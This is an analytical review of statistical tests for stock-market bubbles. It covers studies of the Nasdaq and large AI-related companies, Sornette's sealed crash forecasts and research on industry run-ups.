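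That reading depends on a weak detection. The statistic for the gap is 1.952, against critical values of 1.918 at the 10% level and 2.175 at the 5% level. At the usual 5% level, the adjusted test finds no bubble in the Nasdaq just before the index lost more than three quarters of its value. Chen and colleagues also report nine variations on the dot-com calculation, which change the training period, the measures or their timing. Counting the original, four of the ten versions detect explosive behavior at the 10% level and one does at the 5% level. If the training period ends in 1988 instead of 1990, the test no longer detects it.

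For the AI rally, they train the equation on data from 2006 to 2019 and test the gap through 2025. The statistic is -0.275, far below the 10% critical value of 1.810, and it stays below the critical value in all 121 alternative training windows they tried. One version with nine explanatory variables, including interest rates and other economic data, does reject at the 10% level. However, its critical value is almost the same as the one for the full sample since 1975, which suggests that this version covers the dot-com years and that the signal may come from them.

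Between 2020 and 2025, the actual index was on average about 17% below the predicted one. It was highest relative to the prediction in July 2023, when it was 4% above. Taken literally, this means that technology shares were cheap for most of the AI rally, but it could equally mean that the equation predicts too high a price.

The paper describes the AI rally as a case in which the standard test detects explosive behavior and the adjusted test does not. That description is misleading for the Nasdaq index. The standard test's statistic for 1975 to 2025 is 2.199, the same as for the sample that stops in 2005, because it comes from the dot-com months. The only dates that the standard test flags in the longer sample are November 1999 to March 2000. The adjustment therefore had no AI signal to remove from the Nasdaq, unlike in the simulations, where the standard test produced false detections.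 However, Chen and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Basele, Phillips and Shi that reports explosive behavior in the Nasdaq during the AI boom, so even the standard test's result varies with the data and settings.

### What a bubble can hide

The paper describes a weakness in this adjustment. A share boom makes it cheap for companies to raise money, and they may spend it on computers and research. IT investment and patents then rise because of the bubble, which raises the predicted price and shrinks the gap.

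Suppose fundamental value is $100 and a bubble adds $30. If the boom pays for enough new equipment to raise the predicted price by $18, the gap is only $12. If it raises the predicted price by $30 or more, the gap shows no bubble. In general, the gap contains a fraction $1-\phi$ of the bubble, where $\phi$ is the fraction that the technology measures add to the predicted price.

This is why Chen and colleagues treat the two possible outcomes differently. If the gap is explosive even after the measures have absorbed part of a bubble, the true bubble is at least as big as it looks. If the gap is not explosive, there may have been no bubble, or the measures may have absorbed it. They call the dot-com detection conservative, and say that the AI result puts a limit on how much explosive behavior could remain after the adjustment but doesn't prove that speculation is absent.

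The adjusted test could miss a bubble much more easily in the AI years than in the dot-com years, because its predicted price rises more with IT investment. In the equation for the AI years, a 1% increase in IT investment goes with a 2.14% increase in the predicted price. A bubble that raised share prices by 10% would therefore leave no gap between actual and predicted prices if it also raised IT investment by about 4.6%. In the dot-com equation the coefficient is only 0.456, so the same bubble would have to raise IT investment by about 23% to go undetected.

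It also cannot detect overinvestment. AI servers count as IT investment, so if companies buy far too many, the equation predicts a higher value for technology shares. As a partial check, Chen and colleagues tested whether share returns helped to predict the technology measures during the suspected booms, and found that they did not. But data centers take years to plan and build, so high share prices could affect investment too slowly for this check to detect.

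The most important coefficient is nearly five times as large in one era as in the other (2.14 against 0.456). This is a problem in itself, because the procedure assumes that the relationship between technology and share prices in the training period continues afterwards. The paper also applies the econometrician Bruce Hansen's test of whether the coefficients stayed constant, which rejected constancy in both eras. In response, the paper calls the method a diagnostic whose results depend on its identifying assumptions, which seems right.

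Unstable coefficients also limit the asymmetry. The argument that a detection is strong evidence addresses only one kind of error, a bubble distorting the measures. A detection can still be false if the predicted price is too low for another reason. For example, investors might have come to require a lower return, which none of the three technology measures captures. So the joint-hypothesis problem applies to detections as well.

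### Nvidia, Tesla and the other large technology companies

Chen and colleagues repeated the exercise for the seven large technology companies that the BIS had singled out, using each company's own revenue and research spending per share instead of national measures. This time the unadjusted test detected explosive behavior in Microsoft, Alphabet, Tesla and Nvidia. The evidence was strongest for Nvidia, whose statistic of 4.155 is far above the 1% critical value of 2.657. Nvidia's main recent episode starts in January 2024 and continues to the end of the data in early 2026.

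After the adjustment, the signals for Microsoft, Alphabet and Nvidia disappear. Tesla's remains, and a new one appears for Apple. Neither is much evidence about generative AI, because Tesla's signal comes from 2020 and 2021, when investors were excited about electric vehicles, and Apple's comes from the early to mid-2000s. The authors discount the Apple result because their equation fits Apple poorly and the dates lie outside the training period. That is reasonable, but it shows that in practice they don't take every detection at face value either.

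The adjusted result means that Nvidia's share price kept pace with its revenue and research spending. It doesn't show whether the revenue will last. That revenue comes from other companies' spending on AI chips, so if those companies are overinvesting, Nvidia's revenue and share price could both be too high while the gap between them stays small.

### Allowing for changing volatility

Sarkar and Wells worry about a different source of false detections. Share prices go through calm and turbulent periods, and the turbulent ones tend to persist. The critical values for the usual tests typically come from simulated random walks with constant volatility. In a turbulent period, a few large moves in the same direction can push the test statistic above the critical value even if the price has no tendency to accelerate.

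They use an older relative of the PSY test, by Phillips, Wu and Yu, which fixes the start of the data and moves only the end date forward. It can find only one bubble in each series. They prove that the statistic, scaled by average volatility, still has a known distribution in large samples when volatility changes slowly and persistently. They then simulate thresholds from random walks with changing volatility.

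They use different thresholds for the beginning and the end of a bubble. The first is one tenth of the natural logarithm of the number of trading days, which is 0.69 for 1,000 days. Roughly a tenth of their simulated series without a bubble exceeded it. The second is half of the logarithm, or 3.45 for 1,000 days, and about nine tenths of simulated bubbles stayed above it. To filter out brief spikes, they require the statistic to stay above the first threshold for about two months, and they declare a collapse once it has been below the second for one month.

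Under these rules, a share whose statistic settles at, say, 2 has entered a bubble but is already below the second threshold, at which bubbles end. Only a share with a much higher statistic can stay in a bubble for long. This makes "ongoing" verdicts harder to get, but it also makes the length of an episode depend heavily on the second threshold, which comes from averaging over simulated bubbles with randomly chosen properties.

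The sample covers daily prices for twelve companies: the seven that Chen and colleagues tested, plus TSMC, Broadcom, ASML, Micron and Palantir. For 2022 to 2026, the new test detects explosive behavior in six of them (Nvidia, Alphabet, TSMC, Broadcom, Palantir and Micron), while the older test, with its original thresholds, flags eleven. For 2018 to 2020, the new test flags only Tesla, while the older one flags ten of the eleven companies with enough data. Sarkar and Wells find it implausible that nearly every large technology company was in a bubble in both periods, and count this in favor of their version.

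The paper dates the start of Alphabet's and Micron's bubbles to October 2025 and TSMC's to September 2025, and all three were still going when the data ended. It dates Tesla's from June 2020 to March 2021. For Nvidia it gives two sets of dates, November 2023 to September 2024 in the discussion of results and January to August 2024 elsewhere. It finds no sustained bubble in Microsoft, Apple or Amazon.

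Several things weaken these findings as evidence of overvaluation. First, the test uses only prices. The paper points out that Nvidia's episode began after an earnings surprise in November 2023 and ended when upward revisions slowed, and treats this match with the news as support for its dates. But the price would also jump without a bubble if earnings were much higher than expected.

Nvidia's later share price doesn't support the bubble verdict either. The paper reports a price of about $147 in November 2024, two months after the later of its two collapse dates. That was higher than any closing price during the supposed bubble, so someone who bought at the peak and held until then did not lose money. "Collapse" here means that the price stopped accelerating.

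The choice of companies matters too. Sarkar and Wells picked the largest in each group by market value as of March 2026, and companies get onto such a list partly because their prices have recently risen sharply. If many hundreds of share prices followed random walks, the ones that ended up largest would still show more acceleration than average, and thresholds for a randomly chosen series don't account for this. The problem is probably worst for Micron, whose price had risen steeply just before the list was drawn up.

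The paper also calculates 95% confidence intervals for the coefficient that measures explosive growth, using data from 2022 to 2026. A coefficient of one corresponds to a random walk, and only Micron's interval lies entirely above one. The intervals for Alphabet, TSMC and Nvidia don't rule out a random walk over the whole period, although the recursive test flags part of it as explosive.

### An earlier study that found bubbles almost everywhere

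In *The speculative tech bubbles of US artificial intelligence sector* (*Economics and Business Letters*, 2025), Maghyereh and Awartani ran the GSADF test on daily data for twelve American technology companies from January 2014 to January 2025. They did not adjust for technology. The test rejected "no bubble" at the 10% level or better for every company except Salesforce, with the largest statistics for Nvidia (9.06) and Tesla (7.96).

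They describe the series they tested as the ratio of dividends to price. Tesla, Amazon, Netflix and ServiceNow paid no dividends in those years, so their ratio is zero and has no logarithm. Their statistics must come from something else, perhaps the price itself.

Their dates for Nvidia can be checked with hindsight. The test flagged Nvidia for most of the time from July 2016 to December 2017, and again from January to August 2024. One of the earlier episodes peaked on 27 December 2016, when the share cost about $3 after adjusting for later splits. By November 2024 it cost about fifty times as much. If "bubble" means a price above fundamental value, this looks like the kind of false detection that Chen and colleagues warn about, since Nvidia's later sales justified far more than the 2016 price. Their adjusted test removes most of the 2016 to 2018 signal, leaving minor episodes.

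Maghyereh and Awartani also found that, in all eight companies for which they report results, explosive periods were more common when analysts expected higher earnings. They interpret this as optimism pushing prices above intrinsic value, but it fits at least as well with prices rising because the companies were about to earn more.

### Why the verdicts differ

| | Chen and colleagues, unadjusted | Chen and colleagues, adjusted | Sarkar and Wells | Maghyereh and Awartani |
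|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nasdaq Composite, AI years | none | none | none | not tested |
| Nvidia | January 2024 to early 2026, and earlier | no rejection | late 2023 or January 2024 to August or September 2024 | January to August 2024, and earlier |
| Alphabet | rejection at 10% level | none | October 2025 onward | April 2021 to January 2022 |
| Tesla | July 2020 to December 2021 | 2020 to 2021 | June 2020 to March 2021 | on and off, 2020 to January 2022 |
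| Microsoft | most of 2019 to early 2026 | none | none | rejection at 10% level |
| Apple | no rejection | early to mid-2000s | none | short episodes, 2020 to early 2021 |

The adjustment for technology is the largest source of the disagreement. Without it, all three papers detect explosive behavior in Nvidia, Alphabet and Tesla, though not always in the same years. Their results agree closely on Nvidia in the first half of 2024. Chen and colleagues and Sarkar and Wells mostly see the same acceleration in Nvidia's price, but differ over whether to compare it with revenue before calling it a bubble.

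The choice between testing an index and testing individual companies also matters, because an average can hide a few steep rises. From January 2023 to November 2024, Nvidia's share price rose from about $18 to about $147, while the Nasdaq Composite did not quite double. An index test could show no bubble even if several of the largest companies in the index were badly overpriced. A claim that "AI shares" are in a bubble is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies which shares.

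Sample dates explain some of the remaining difference. Maghyereh and Awartani's data end in January 2025, before Alphabet's and TSMC's latest rises began. Sarkar and Wells start most of their company samples in 2022, when technology shares fell heavily, whereas Chen and colleagues go back to each company's stock-market listing or to 1990. The index data in the adjusted test end in December 2025, so they include at most three months of the episodes that Sarkar and Wells call ongoing. But the company data run to early 2026, and the adjusted test still finds nothing in Alphabet.

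Volatility probably explains less of the older test's tendency to flag nearly everything than Sarkar and Wells suggest. Maghyereh and Awartani computed their critical values with a wild bootstrap, a simulation method that preserves the real data's changes in volatility, and still flagged eleven of twelve companies. Microsoft is the best case for the volatility explanation, since the standard test finds a nearly continuous seven-year explosive phase and the volatility-robust test finds no sustained episode.

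### What could have counted against each method

Both 2026 papers checked their method on periods for which the answer seemed known. Chen and colleagues ran the adjusted test on 1985 to 1990 and 2010 to 2019, two periods they regard as free of bubbles, and it detected none. Detecting one would have been a clear failure. They also ran it on the dot-com boom, where it should have detected a bubble, but only four of ten versions did. This weakens the AI result more than Chen and colleagues acknowledge. If a test often misses the dot-com bubble, its failure to detect a bubble in AI shares is poor evidence that there isn't one.

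Future data could also contradict the fitted equation, which is a strength. The equation predicts the Nasdaq's level from IT investment, patents and productivity. If the index fell by half while all three measures kept rising, the prediction would be far above the price, and it would be hard to maintain that the equation measures fundamental value. For the test to be fair, someone would have to publish the coefficients in advance and keep them fixed, because refitting the equation to data from after the crash would bring the prediction back in line with the price.

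Sarkar and Wells checked their test on the Nasdaq of the 1990s and found a bubble from April 1995 to September 2000. The older test dates the start to June 1995, and they present their earlier signal as an advantage, but it did not help as a warning of overvaluation. An investor who bought at the beginning of April 1995, when the Nasdaq was a little over 800, was still ahead at the bottom of the crash in October 2002, when it was above 1,100. Chen and colleagues date the speculative part of the same boom from December 1999, more than four years after Sarkar and Wells's start date.

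Because Sarkar and Wells define a bubble by how the price moves, no later price can show that a detection was wrong. Their claims about Alphabet, TSMC and Micron become claims about value only with an added prediction, for instance that each share will return less than the S&P 500 over the five years after its bubble began, which could be checked in the autumn of 2030. All three companies depend on demand for AI, so the same events would mostly help or hurt them all, and three correct predictions would be only slightly stronger evidence than one.

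## Didier Sornette's sealed forecasts of when bubbles would end

The PSY test can flag a price that has been accelerating, but it doesn't estimate when the rise will end. Didier Sornette, a physicist who studies financial markets, thought he could estimate that date. In November 2009 his group at ETH Zurich started the Financial Bubble Experiment, in which it published such estimates in a form that nobody could alter afterwards. Reliable estimates would have answered Fama's objection that nobody has shown price declines to be predictable.

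In *The Financial Bubble Experiment* (2009), Sornette, Woodard and colleagues proposed to test whether researchers can diagnose a bubble before it ends, and whether they can bracket its end with probabilistic forecasts that do better than chance. They worked in real time because researchers who test a method on past crashes can keep adjusting it until it detects them.

### How the group sealed its forecasts

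The group kept each forecast document secret and published only its digital fingerprint, a string of characters that a public formula called a hash function computes from a file. Changing a single comma in the file produces a completely different string, and nobody can work back from the string to the text. The group posted the fingerprints on arXiv, a public server for research papers that dates every upload and keeps old versions, so readers didn't have to trust the group's own dates. About six months later the group released the documents, and anyone could recompute the fingerprints and compare them with the published ones.

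The group first used MD5, a hash function for which people already knew how to make two different files with the same fingerprint. A dishonest forecaster could have prepared one file predicting a crash and another predicting calm, then revealed whichever came true. Four days after the launch, the group added fingerprints from stronger hash functions.

Secrecy kept the forecasts from influencing the market while they were open, and the public list of fingerprints kept the group from quietly dropping its failures. But Sornette and his coauthors did not seal a rule for judging the forecasts. They admitted that they would ideally have defined success precisely in advance, and left this for future work. The forecasts gave dates and named price series but set no threshold, so it was not quite possible to settle whether they had come true. Medical researchers try to avoid this problem by registering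 a trial's main outcome measure before they see any results.

### The log-periodic power law

Yan, Woodard and Sornette (2010), in *Diagnosis and Prediction of Tipping Points in Financial Markets*, describe the group's model as a combination of the theory of rational bubbles, research on imitation among investors, and the physics of abrupt changes of state. It assumes that during a bubble the logarithm of the price follows this curve:

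$$\ln p(t) = A + (t_c - t)^m \left[ B + C \cos(\omega \ln(t_c - t) - \phi) \right]$$

- $p(t)$ is the price at time $t$, and $t_c$ is the critical time, when the bubble is most likely to end.
- $A$ is the logarithm of the price that the curve reaches at $t_c$.
- $B$ is a negative number that sets how far the price still has to rise.
- $m$ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how sharply growth speeds up near $t_c$.
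- $C$ sets the size of the waves around the trend, $\omega$ how quickly they bunch together, and $\phi$ where they start.

Without the waves, and with $m = 0.5$, $B = -0.1$ and time in months, the log price is 0.4 below its final level sixteen months before the critical time, 0.3 below at nine months, 0.2 below at four months and 0.1 below at one month. Each 0.1 step up to the final level is a price rise of about 10.5%, and the steps take seven, five, three and one months. The growth rate would be infinite at $t_c$, so the price has to stop following this path by then.

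The waves speed up in a similar way. If $\omega$ is about 9, each wave takes about half as long as the one before, so the peaks could come, for example, sixteen, eight, four, two and one months before the end. The waves are called "log-periodic" because they are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale of the time remaining.

In Sornette's explanation of the curve, traders copy one another. When imitation is weak, their buying and selling mostly cancel out. As it strengthens, a small disturbance can make many of them sell together, so a crash becomes more likely. Investors will hold the asset only if its price rises fast enough to compensate them for that risk. In the earlier example of a rational bubble, a 10% yearly chance of collapse required growth of 20% a year to give an expected return of 8%. A 20% chance would require 35%, and a 30% chance would require 54%. The price therefore rises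 faster and faster as the risk of a crash grows. Sornette attributes the waves in the curve to competition between investors who expect further gains and investors who fear a crash.

The crash can come before $t_c$, or the bubble can end without a crash as growth levels off. Like the PSY test, the model contains no estimate of fundamental value, so an asset it identifies as being in a bubble is not necessarily overvalued.

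A computer estimates $t_c$ by searching for the parameter values that bring the curve closest to past prices. Sornette's group fitted the curve to many stretches of each price series, with different start and end dates, and discarded fits with implausible parameters. It also fitted ten artificial series with similar random noise. The middle 60% of the resulting critical times gave a narrow forecast window, and the middle 90% gave a wider one. For Brazil's main share index, 69 of 212 stretches produced an acceptable fit. For a Merrill Lynch index of European corporate bonds, only 11 of 619 did, but the group still issued a forecast.

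### The first four forecasts

The group revealed its first results on 3 May 2010. The table compares the group's verdicts with those under a stricter standard, which requires a fall of at least 10% to begin inside the wider window.

| Asset | 90% window | Sornette and colleagues' verdict | Largest fall after the forecast | Stricter standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazilian shares | 19 October to 17 December 2009 | change of regime inside the window | 11% in 30 days, about two weeks after the window closed | miss |
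| European corporate bonds | 11 October 2009 to 9 February 2010 | bubble had ended 1 to 2 months before the forecast | 0.7% in 13 days | miss |
| Gold | 13 October 2009 to 7 September 2010 | change of regime inside the window | 13% in 68 days | hit |
| Cotton | 5 December 2009 to 9 April 2010 | partial success or failure | 12% in 32 days | hit |

If each window had a 90% chance of containing such a fall, two or fewer hits out of four would happen only about 5% of the time. This test isn't quite fair to the group, which had forecast a "change of regime" rather than falls of 10%. But the two hits are also weaker evidence than they look. Gold's window was nearly eleven months long and ran four months past the day of the reveal. The group noted that cotton's fall was comparable to others in the previous year, and that its indicators still showed a growing bubble.

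Neither fall would have helped an investor who took the forecast as a sign of overvaluation, because gold rose from a peak of about $1,200 an ounce in December 2009 to almost $1,900 in September 2011, and cotton more than doubled by early 2011.

ETH Zurich's press release, *The Financial Bubble Experiment* (2010), announced that all four assets had shown a clear regime shift, but the paper found no clear change in cotton.

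### Why a "change of regime" is easy to find

The press release defines a regime shift as a change from strong growth to moderate growth or decline, or the reverse. The bond index met this definition when its growth slowed from 20% a year to 9.1%, which few people would call the end of a bubble.

The group's method of choosing assets made such slowdowns likely. It scanned thousands of price series and picked those with the strongest signs of accelerating growth. Series that stand out partly by luck usually become more ordinary afterwards. For example, the group measured the percentage of the previous 90 trading days on which the price rose. For Brazilian stocks, this peaked at 65% inside the forecast window and then fell back to about 50%, which the group counted as evidence of a change. Tossing a coin 90 times gives at least 65% heads about 0.2% of the time, so a search through thousands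 of series should find several such runs by chance, and nearly all of them will then drift back towards half.

Even the 10% standard is lenient. A price that moves at random, with no trend and a typical yearly movement of 20%, has roughly an 80% chance of falling 10% from some peak within six months. Its chance of falling 20% is only about 20%, so we would learn much more from a correct forecast of the larger fall.

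The group had a reason not to test its forecasts on large crashes. They happen once or twice a decade, so collecting enough for a statistical test could take longer than an academic career. But to use smaller events, the group needed to know how often those happen regardless of the forecasts. It could have estimated this by scoring randomly placed windows, or assets without the signal, on the same measures. The first paper says only that "better than chance" remained to be quantified.

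### Two more rounds

In May 2010, *The Financial Bubble Experiment* (Sornette, Woodard and colleagues, 2010) named seven more bubbles under seal and gave windows for when four of them would end. One was the Nasdaq Composite, with a 60% window from 5 July to 12 August and a 90% window from 28 May to 19 August. The index had already peaked on 23 April. It fell by about 14% between the forecast and its lowest close of the year on 2 July, three days before the narrower window opened. The group had picked a market that was about to fall, but the dates were too late to help anyone avoid most of the loss.

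The third round, in November 2010, was much larger. In *The Financial Bubble Experiment*, Woodard, Sornette and Fedorovsky (2010) identified 27 bubbles and gave windows for when 25 of them would end. After revealing the forecasts in May 2011, they scored them 1, 0 or -1 and described the scores as "somewhat subjective". They gave 24 of the 27 diagnoses a 1 and none a -1. Of the 25 windows, 15 received a 1, five a 0 and three a -1, and two were left blank.

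Most of the 15 successes in the 23 scored windows came from the same event. Woodard and his coauthors marked the assets that had a major correction within three days of their last data, on 10 November 2010, and at least 13 of the 15 successes are among them. Shares and commodities around the world dipped together that week, so the round is closer to one or two independent tests than to 23.

The size of the dip affected the scores less than one might expect. The Nasdaq-100, an index of large Nasdaq companies, scored 1 for a fall of about 5% that it recovered by the end of the year. Cotton is the most impressive case. Its 60% window lasted only from 12 to 13 November, and the price fell by more than a fifth that month, but it reached a new record early in 2011.

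The silver forecast shows why diagnosing a bubble and predicting when it will end should be scored separately. The forecast window for the end of silver's bubble was 8 to 29 November 2010. The price rose by more than half over the following months, then fell by about a quarter in the first week of May 2011, just as the group opened the sealed document. The group gave itself a 1 for the diagnosis and a 0 for the date.

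### The dispute over the fits

James Feigenbaum had tested the model years before the experiment and found that the waves were no longer statistically significant if he left out the last year of data before a crash. Sornette and Johansen (2001), in *Significance of log-periodic precursors to financial crashes*, replied that a year was too far in advance, and that their own predictions had used data ending within a few months of the critical time $t_c$. They argued that the waves greatly improve the estimate of $t_c$ because the fit can "lock in" on them. They conceded that their earlier papers had not stated a precise method for predicting crashes.

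Brée, Challet and Peirano (2010), in *Prediction accuracy and sloppiness of log-periodic functions*, fitted the curve to the 834 days before the 1987 crash in Hong Kong. They restarted the search from 20,000 different points because many combinations of parameters look like the best one locally. Changing some combinations made the fit much worse, but changing others, including ones that shift the critical time $t_c$, made almost no difference. If an analyst moves $t_c$ and adjusts the phase $\phi$ to compensate, the curve passes almost as close to the data as before.

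This is why small changes in the data can move the forecast a lot. Brée and colleagues report that adding or removing one observation sometimes changes whether the method finds a bubble. The forecast also depends on the start date. A bubble is supposed to begin at the lowest price since the previous crash, but in one study researchers had moved the start later for four of the eight Hong Kong bubbles.

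They then tested the model under the best possible conditions, estimating $t_c$ from 1,000 artificial price series generated from the formula itself with realistic noise added. About 60 trading days before the end, the estimates were correct on average, but the typical error for a single series was about half of the time remaining. An analyst with 60 days to go would therefore need a 95% window running from the next day to 120 days ahead. A real market has only one price series at a time, and it may not follow the formula at all. Brée and colleagues concluded that the usual windows were probably too narrow.

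They also found that fitting the curve without waves made the estimate of $t_c$ only slightly worse, which undercuts the argument about locking in.

Proponents of Sornette's method had claimed that all five bubbles they identified in the S&P 500 between 1950 and 2008 came before well-known crashes. Brée and colleagues defined a crash as a fall of more than 15% within twelve weeks and found twelve. Only two of the five bubbles preceded one, so by this definition the method gave three false alarms and missed ten crashes.

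Later work tried to answer these criticisms. Stella (2026) describes the current practice in *ECHO*, a bachelor's thesis from the University of Bologna. Filimonov and Sornette rewrote the formula so that the computer searches over only three parameters, which reduces false best fits. Analysts also reject a fit unless $B$ is negative, $m$ lies between 0.1 and 0.9, $\omega$ lies between 4.8 and 13, and the waves are small enough not to swamp the trend. They repeat the fit over many time windows and report the share that passes as a measure of confidence.

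These changes make the method more disciplined, and the confidence share at least shows how sensitive the result is to the start date. But a share of 15%, for example, means little unless we know how often ordinary price series reach it. One way to find out is to run the method on data without log-periodic waves. *When Is Log-Periodic Power-Law Analysis Useful for Predicting Network Collapse?* (2026) does this for failing networks. A check that only counted waves gave false alarms on such data, while a stricter combination of checks gave none. The stricter checks also showed that the method was unsuited to the study's simulated collapses, for which it gave no reliable early warning.

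### Forecasts for AI and technology shares

In *Magnificent 7*, Grobys (2025) fitted the model to the seven large technology companies with data up to 17 January 2025. He reported significant bubble patterns in four of them, with critical times in mid-February for Alphabet, mid-May for Apple and early June for Microsoft and Amazon.

Alphabet's date was good, as its shares peaked on 4 February 2025 and fell about 30% by 8 April. The other three stocks also fell steeply that spring, when President Trump announced large tariffs, but their critical times came weeks after the low. Microsoft was at a record high in early June and kept rising. By the end of October, all three of these stocks cost more than on their forecast dates.

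It is unclear what would have refuted this forecast. Grobys cites Sornette's view that the model systematically dates a crash too late, so a crash before the forecast date would fit the theory. A slowdown at the critical time would fit too, and Grobys warns in the abstract that government policy could disrupt the pattern. The forecasts were also unsealed. The journal received the paper in February 2025 but accepted it only in September, after all the forecast dates had passed, and the journal's record doesn't show what the first version contained.

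The fits are weak. Microsoft's $m$ is 0.9999, and at $m = 1$ the trend is a straight line in the log price, which means steady growth with no acceleration. Apple's is 0.98 and Amazon's 0.92. Alphabet's $m$ is acceptable, but its $\omega$ of 4.13 is too low. All four companies therefore fail the filters that Stella lists. Grobys tested whether the gap between the price and the curve kept returning to zero, but that shows only that the curve tracks the price. To check stability, he refitted the model 20 times with progressively later start dates. In 18 of those fits, Amazon's critical time was exactly 121 trading days ahead, which looks more like the edge of the computer's search range than a property of Amazon's shares.

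Stella applied the filters to the same seven companies, with data from late 2022 to mid-2026, and found no valid signal in any of them. The curves explained 79% to 96% of the variation in each price, but the formula can fit almost any rising series. For six of the seven companies, the fitted value of $m$ was at its upper limit.

The Nasdaq Composite did pass. Stella's critical times for it ran from September 2026 to January 2027, with a median in mid-October. Only the 12 longest of the 81 windows supported the signal. He called the date an indication, not a forecast.

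He defended the thesis on 22 July 2026, and the Nasdaq reached a record in October. By early November it had fallen at least 10% from its peak, which *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (Stanciuc, 2026) linked to votes for limits on data centers in the US midterm elections. On 20 November it stood at 23,085 during trading (The Bull, *Nasdaq Composite Moves Red On Year, As Tech Sells Down*, 2026), about 16% below the record.

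This is the model's best result on AI-related shares, and Stella deserves credit for publishing a date before the fall. But the Nasdaq Composite fell by at least 10% from a peak in every year from 2018 to 2025. At that rate, a five-month window chosen at random has about a 40% chance of containing the start of such a fall. Stanciuc also reports a cause from outside the market, whereas in the model, crashes result from imitation among traders. A market full of imitators might well have overreacted to the news, though.

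One correct date isn't enough to tell skill from luck at those odds. A convincing test would seal forecast windows for the Nasdaq and several dozen other indices, state how large a fall counts as a hit, and compare the hits with those of randomly placed windows of the same length. It would also have to run for several years, because share indices tend to fall together, as they did in November 2010.

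## Shares that double: how often a crash follows

Sornette's group never worked out how often prices fall when nobody has forecast a fall, so it couldn't say how much its forecasts added. In *Bubbles for Fama* (2018), Greenwood, Shleifer and You began with that kind of count, listing every case since 1928 in which the shares of an American industry had at least doubled within two years while far outpacing the market, and then checking how many crashed. This method needs only definitions of a run-up and a crash, not an estimate of fundamental value or a fitted curve.

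### The two definitions

Greenwood and colleagues sorted American shares into 48 industries and ignored any industry with fewer than ten companies. They calculated each industry's monthly return as an average over its companies, weighted by market value. An industry has a run-up at the end of a month if it meets three conditions:

- It has returned at least 100% over the past two years.
- It has beaten the whole stock market by at least 100 percentage points over those two years. If the market gained 40%, the industry needs 140%.
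- It has returned at least 50% over the past five years, which excludes rebounds from an earlier collapse. (The notes to the paper's tables give 100% here, so anyone repeating the study should try both.)

A crash is a fall of at least 40% from any level the industry reaches in the 24 months after it first meets these conditions. If an industry stands at 100 when it qualifies, climbs to 160 and drops to 96, it has crashed, although someone who bought when it qualified has lost only 4%.

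The window is short so that nobody could flag an industry in 1996 and claim to have been right when it crashed in 2000. Each run-up therefore has a known date by which a crash must happen to count.

### Forty run-ups

Only 40 run-ups met the conditions, and 21 of them ended in a crash. By comparison, an industry picked in a random month had a 14% chance of crashing within two years. Greenwood and colleagues repeated the count for 38 other countries, using broader sectors. They found 107 run-ups in 31 of those countries, and 53 of them ended in a crash. The normal crash rate in this sample was 24%.

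Crashes were more common after larger run-ups. The table shows how often they followed when the required two-year gain, both absolute and relative to the market, was set at levels other than 100%.

| Required gain | American run-ups | Share that crashed | Foreign run-ups | Share that crashed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 168 | 20% | 237 | 36% |
| 75% | 77 | 36% | 153 | 42% |
| 100% | 40 | 53% | 107 | 50% |
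| 125% | 21 | 76% | 74 | 53% |
| 150% | 15 | 80% | 51 | 67% |

Average returns look much less alarming than the number of crashes. The 40 industries gained 7% on average in the year after the signal and 0% over two years, the same as the market. Gains and losses roughly cancelled out over the two years, when the 21 industries that crashed lost 42% on average and the other 19 gained 46%.

### Why Fama and his critics can both cite it

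Fama claimed that a steep rise doesn't predict a decline, and on average it didn't. An investor who sold every industry at the signal and bought the whole market instead would have been no better off. In the 21 crash cases, prices rose another 30% on average before they peaked, about half a year after the signal. Software shares met the conditions in March 1999, gained 59% over the next eleven months and then fell by 60%. Healthcare shares met them in April 1978 and returned another 70% over two years without crashing.

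Fama's critics can point to the crash rate, which was nearly four times the normal one. Volatile industries both soar and crash more often, but Greenwood and colleagues found that allowing for past volatility only slightly weakened the link between run-ups and crashes. A larger run-up also didn't make another boom more likely. Greenwood adds in the slides for *Bubbles for Fama* that a regulator or central bank may care about crashes because of their consequences, whatever average returns are.

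Neither argument quite settles whether the shares were overvalued, because overvalued shares should return less than investors require, and the required return is normally well above zero. The paper's figures allow a rough check. Over an average two-year period, American industries returned 21 percentage points more than Treasury bills (short-term government debt). After a run-up, they returned 10 points less than Treasury bills. That figure has a standard error of about 11 points, so the true figure could easily be zero, and Fama is right in that sense. But it is 31 points below the normal return, which is nearly three standard errors.

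This suggests that industries were too expensive after run-ups, unless investors at those times required almost no reward for risk. It is weaker evidence that those industries in particular were too expensive, because the whole market also returned 10 points less than Treasury bills over the same periods. Run-ups tend to happen when all shares are expensive. The result also depends heavily on a few very bad periods, such as the years after 1929.

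A crash isn't proof of overvaluation at the time of the signal either. Precious-metal shares met the conditions in December 1979, more than doubled by September 1980 and then fell by 48%. They count as a crash, but someone who bought them at the signal was still 9% ahead two years later. (Treasury bills would have returned more.)

### Which run-ups crashed

Greenwood and colleagues then looked for anything visible at the time of the signal that separated the two groups. These features differed most clearly:

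- **Price path.** In the crash cases, more of the gain came in the second year. The authors subtract the first year's return from the two-year return, which gives 123 points for the crash cases and 91 for the others.
- **Volatility.** Industries that crashed had become more volatile over the past year compared with other shares. The rest had become slightly calmer.
- **Share issuance.** In the crash cases, 34% of companies had recently gone public or increased their number of shares by at least 5%, against 22% in the others.
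- **Newer companies.** Their shares had risen disproportionately in the industries that crashed.
- **The whole market's price.** The average ratio of share prices to ten years of average earnings was 25 in the crash cases and 19 in the others.

Trading volume was high both in the industries that crashed and in those that didn't, so it didn't help tell them apart. Sales growth didn't help either in the American data, because nearly all 40 industries had fast-growing sales, including those that crashed. This matters for AI because people who defend AI share prices often point to fast-growing revenue.

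A few of the features on this list probably stand out by luck, because eleven were tested on 40 cases. Under the strictest correction for this, only the price path still distinguishes the American crashes, and only at the 10% level. The result for company age is also inconsistent, since the industries that crashed had older companies than the others in America but younger ones abroad.

### How much forty cases can show

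With 40 independent cases and a crash rate of about 50%, the usual approximate 95% interval is

$$0.5 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{40}} \approx 0.5 \pm 0.155$$

or 35% to 65%. But the cases aren't independent. Automobiles, chemicals, electrical equipment and utilities all met the conditions in 1928 or 1929 and crashed together. Five more crashes came at the end of the dot-com boom.

Grouped by date, the 21 crashes come from about eight stock market falls, and the 19 run-ups that didn't crash come from about a dozen separate periods. If the study contains only 20 independent cases, the interval widens to between 28% and 72%. Counting each group once also lowers the estimated crash rate to 40% (eight of 20), with an interval of roughly 19% to 61%, because the crashes are more bunched together than the other run-ups.

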